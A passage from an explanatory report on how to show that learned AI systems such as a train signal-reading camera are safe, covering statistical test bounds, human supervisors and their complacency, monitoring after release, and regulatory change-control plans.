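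The zero-failure bound means that a company relying on its own record has to expand cautiously. After n trips without a serious failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. The company might therefore expect up to three serious failures in the next n trips, or up to 30 in the next 10n. This assumes that the new trips resemble the old ones, but a million trips on suburban streets are weak evidence about freeways. Other road users also take part in each new stage of the test without having agreed to it.

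### A responsible person

Schäbe and Shubinsky recommend using AI mainly as an assistant to the developer, who checks the results and keeps full responsibility. The assistant might collect references, look for trends in data or suggest a mathematical model. For the signal camera, it could propose that the colour scores follow a bell curve. The developer would test this against the data and against what is known about lamps and lenses. The train would then carry a simple formula that people understand, and nobody would have to prove that a network is safe. This works well when a simple model exists, but developers usually turn to learned systems because they have not found one.

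A person can also supervise the system in service, as the driver does on the shunting locomotive. Shubinsky and colleagues conclude from prototypes that automatic train operation cannot yet be trusted to protect trains without an operator's involvement. The calculation for a checker also applies to the driver. If the driver catches nine out of ten misread signals, a camera that misreads 1 in 1,000 is enough to keep the combined error rate to 1 in 10,000, and testing the camera takes 2,995 cases instead of 29,956.

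People are unreliable at checking a machine that is nearly always right. Penquitt and colleagues' finding that labellers sometimes accept an answer already on the screen is consistent with this. If the driver grows used to correct readings and catches only half of the mistakes, the same system fails five times as often as permitted. Low sun may also mislead the driver and the camera at the same moment. A safety argument that relies on a person therefore needs evidence of how well people perform this task after months of routine, and collecting that evidence requires a separate sample. The driver's legal responsibility is not a substitute for this evidence, because a driver can be fully responsible for a red signal that nobody could have seen in time.

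### Measuring after release

Testing can continue once the system is in service. In the safe.trAIn process, an independent assessor approves the safety case, and the operator then monitors the safety-relevant parameters while the train runs. IMDRF's draft includes separate steps for monitoring and for evaluating real-world performance. The EU's AI Act also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, and the EU has told the Commission to publish guidance on such plans by September 2027. The FDA (2026) asked in August for views on how to monitor generative AI devices after release.

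Large fleets encounter many cases, but an encounter is useful as a test only if someone knows the right answer. Suppose 1,000 trains keep a random 1 in 1,000 of their encounters, about 100,000 a year, and people label them all, which takes 1,000 hours at 36 seconds each. If the camera misreads the signal once in 10,000 encounters, they will find about ten errors in a year. If wear on the lenses doubles the rate, they will find about 20. An alarm set at 16 errors would have an 84% chance of detecting that change, and about a 5% chance of going off if the rate had not changed. But detection would take a year, during which the fleet would misread about 10,000 additional signals, almost all of them outside the labelled sample.

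Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when a single failure can kill people. It is more useful when mistakes are frequent and mild, or when a driver or checker prevents harm while the operator counts the errors. Each error caught this way is also a new training example.

Developers will want to use those examples to improve the system, but the improved version is no longer the system they tested. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes planned changes in advance, together with the tests that each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It still needs new test data, because results from the same held-back patients become less reliable each time it tests another update on them.
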